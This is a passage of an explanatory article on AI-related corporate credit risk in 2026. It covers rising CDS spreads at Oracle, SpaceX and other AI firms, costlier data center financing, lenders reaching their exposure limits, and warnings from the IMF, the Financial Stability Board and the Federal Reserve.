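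Investors in ordinary corporate bonds were also calm. The extra yield on investment-grade debt had hardly changed since the start of September, according to Goldman Sachs data in *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱！AI债务狂潮还能坚持多久？* (许). If Oracle had been the first sign of a general credit problem, that extra yield would probably have risen at least a little.

### The case that Oracle is an early sign

The opposing argument is that Oracle's debt can't be the common cause of the rise in credit default swaps, because the swaps of companies with very different balance sheets rose together. In late July, the swaps of Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia had all recently reached records, according to 财闻's *敲响警钟！英伟达、甲骨文、Alphabet等AI巨头CDS均升至纪录高位* (2026). Most of them set new records in October.

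SpaceX is the strongest evidence against treating Oracle as an outlier. The cost of insuring its debt rose about as much as Oracle's between June and late November, although the two companies' finances are very different. SpaceX reported more cash than total liabilities, yet its spread rose by 186 basis points, from about 110 to 296. Oracle's spread was no higher than 198 in June, so it rose by at least 179 over the same months.

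Lenders also have reasons to worry about SpaceX. Its cash would cover about five quarters of capital expenditure, at $18.4 billion a quarter, if no other money came in. Two weeks after listing its shares, it sold $25 billion of bonds, and by October it was seeking another $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. By then, its bonds due in 2056 were trading at about 85 cents on the dollar. Lenders were probably reacting to the debt SpaceX was about to take on, as they had with Oracle a year earlier.

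SoftBank's spread was 424 basis points in mid-October, when Oracle's was 288. Both companies have tied much of their future to OpenAI, so their spreads may reflect exposure to OpenAI more than exposure to AI in general.

Many of the new debts depend on the same few AI customers. Broadcom, which designs custom chips, had been raising $60 billion to supply chips to Anthropic, including $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion that ranks behind it. It was also discussing a similar deal for OpenAI, worth $30 billion according to Bloomberg or as much as $50 billion according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's draft share prospectus reportedly showed more than $500 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure. If one of these labs couldn't pay, even lenders who thought they had spread their risk might take losses on a cloud company, a chip financing and several developers at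 once.

Steven Kohlenstein, a bond fund manager at T. Rowe Price, made roughly this point to explain why he thought prices might not fully reflect the risk. Chipmakers and large cloud companies support many weaker borrowers through guarantees and long contracts. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, worried that lenders might eventually become unwilling to finance more debt that relies on the same small group.

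These companies share customers, but they are not all equally risky. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and one may prosper because the other is struggling, as share prices on 4 December suggested.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Oracle's balance sheet largely explains why its debt costs several times as much to insure as Nvidia's, but it does little to explain why the cost rose for both companies. Oracle is a reasonable guide to companies that have to keep borrowing before their data centers earn much, such as CoreWeave and many developers. It is a much worse guide to Microsoft or Alphabet, which could lose a great deal of money on AI and still repay their lenders.

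### Dearer loans for other builders

The clearest spillover from Oracle came from the notice it sent in September to the developer of its New Mexico campus. Investors had already been asking when a customer could walk away from an unfinished data center. They worried more after the notice, according to a story on 金融界 that Gestión's *Wall Street empieza a ahogarse en la ola de deuda de la IA* (2026) credits to Bloomberg. One hedge fund turned down a data center deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer who works on such financings had seen similar clauses that took effect after 180 days.

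*The Information* reported that three banks that had helped lead loans for Oracle's sites, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ, had become more cautious about data center projects. Its sources also said that the New Mexico loan was well structured and that Oracle would have to pay rent even if the site had no power. If they are right, the notice worried lenders more than its legal effect justified, though one banker still expected some banks to ask for stronger protection.

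Other builders were soon paying more to borrow, including some with no connection to Oracle. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, and had to pay 7.875 percent interest and promise to repay some of the principal early. Lenders used to consider a strong tenant like Meta nearly enough security. All four junk-rated data center bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten issued in the previous twelve months, though four deals are a small sample.

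By late October, at least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and loan markets yielded 10 percent or more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer investors more than 11 percent on a $5 billion loan for Volta, one of the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. A project expected to return 12 percent on $1 billion borrowed at 11 percent would clear only $10 million a year, and a short delay could wipe that out.

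Roughly half of the increase in data center bond yields came from a general rise in interest rates that affected almost all borrowers, rather than from fear of AI debt. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said that yields on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from under 5 percent early in the year to nearly 7 percent. Ten-year US government bond yields rose from about 4.25 percent in February, when Oracle sold its own ten-year bonds, to about 5.3 percent in early October, the highest since 2002.

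CoreWeave alarmed lenders more than Oracle did in mid-October. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose above 15 percent. That was over 10 percentage points more than the yield on government bonds, a gap that usually marks debt as distressed. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), quoting Reuters, called the fall in the bonds' price one of the clearest tests so far of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) as a source of money for AI.

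Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that week that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing". Cape Fear Advisors disputed this, citing CoreWeave's filings. Since the spring, CoreWeave had priced two loans of each of two types, and in both cases the second loan cost more than the first. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares and sells it chips.

In early autumn, no large deal had been withdrawn, and developers were accepting higher costs to get their sites open. That began to change in November. The data center operator QTS cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). Its owner, the investment firm Blackstone, could probably have raised more by paying more, but chose not to. Some investors thought the yield was too low, and others already held as much QTS debt as they could.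 Some neoclouds shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). That article, which summarizes a Reuters report, also mentions a fall in technology shares and voters' opposition to data centers.

Lenders reaching their limits for the industry may be a bigger problem than lenders losing confidence. A large European bank was close to its limit and said it could take five months to sell a loan or pass on its risk. Some insurers that usually take part of this risk had reached their limits months earlier. One company's loans can therefore crowd out another's even if both are sound. Apollo, a large investment firm, was involved in three big chip financings under discussion in October, for Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom.

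Oracle planned for outside investors to set up a company that would buy the chips and rent them to Oracle. That would keep the borrowing off Oracle's books, but the investors would still need room for the debt in their portfolios.

### What officials have said

In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow investment in AI and hurt companies that rely on circular financing, in which suppliers and customers fund each other's purchases. It put the large cloud companies at the center of these arrangements, but judged the effect on financial stability "modest currently". That was reasonable at the time, but it is weak evidence about the risk after the autumn, because in April Oracle's swaps cost about half of what they would in December and CoreWeave's bonds had not yet collapsed.

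The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from many countries, was more concerned about lending that nobody could measure. Shaping Tomorrow reports that in May the board estimated banks had lent or promised about $220 billion to private credit funds, while commercial estimates ran from $270 billion to $500 billion. These figures cover all private credit, not just AI, but AI companies were increasingly borrowing from such funds. A bank that had refused to finance a data center might therefore have lent to a fund that did.

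Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in the autumn that technology companies were selling so many bonds that they were crowding out other borrowers, and that this was one reason government bond yields had risen. Data centers and AI infrastructure accounted for at least 5.8 percent of the world's bond sales in 2026, three times their share the year before, according to Bloomberg data that 董 cites. That is enough to affect yields somewhat, but probably not enough to explain most of the rise. If Warsh is right, homebuyers and governments are already paying slightly more to borrow because of AI borrowing, even though no large AI borrower has defaulted.
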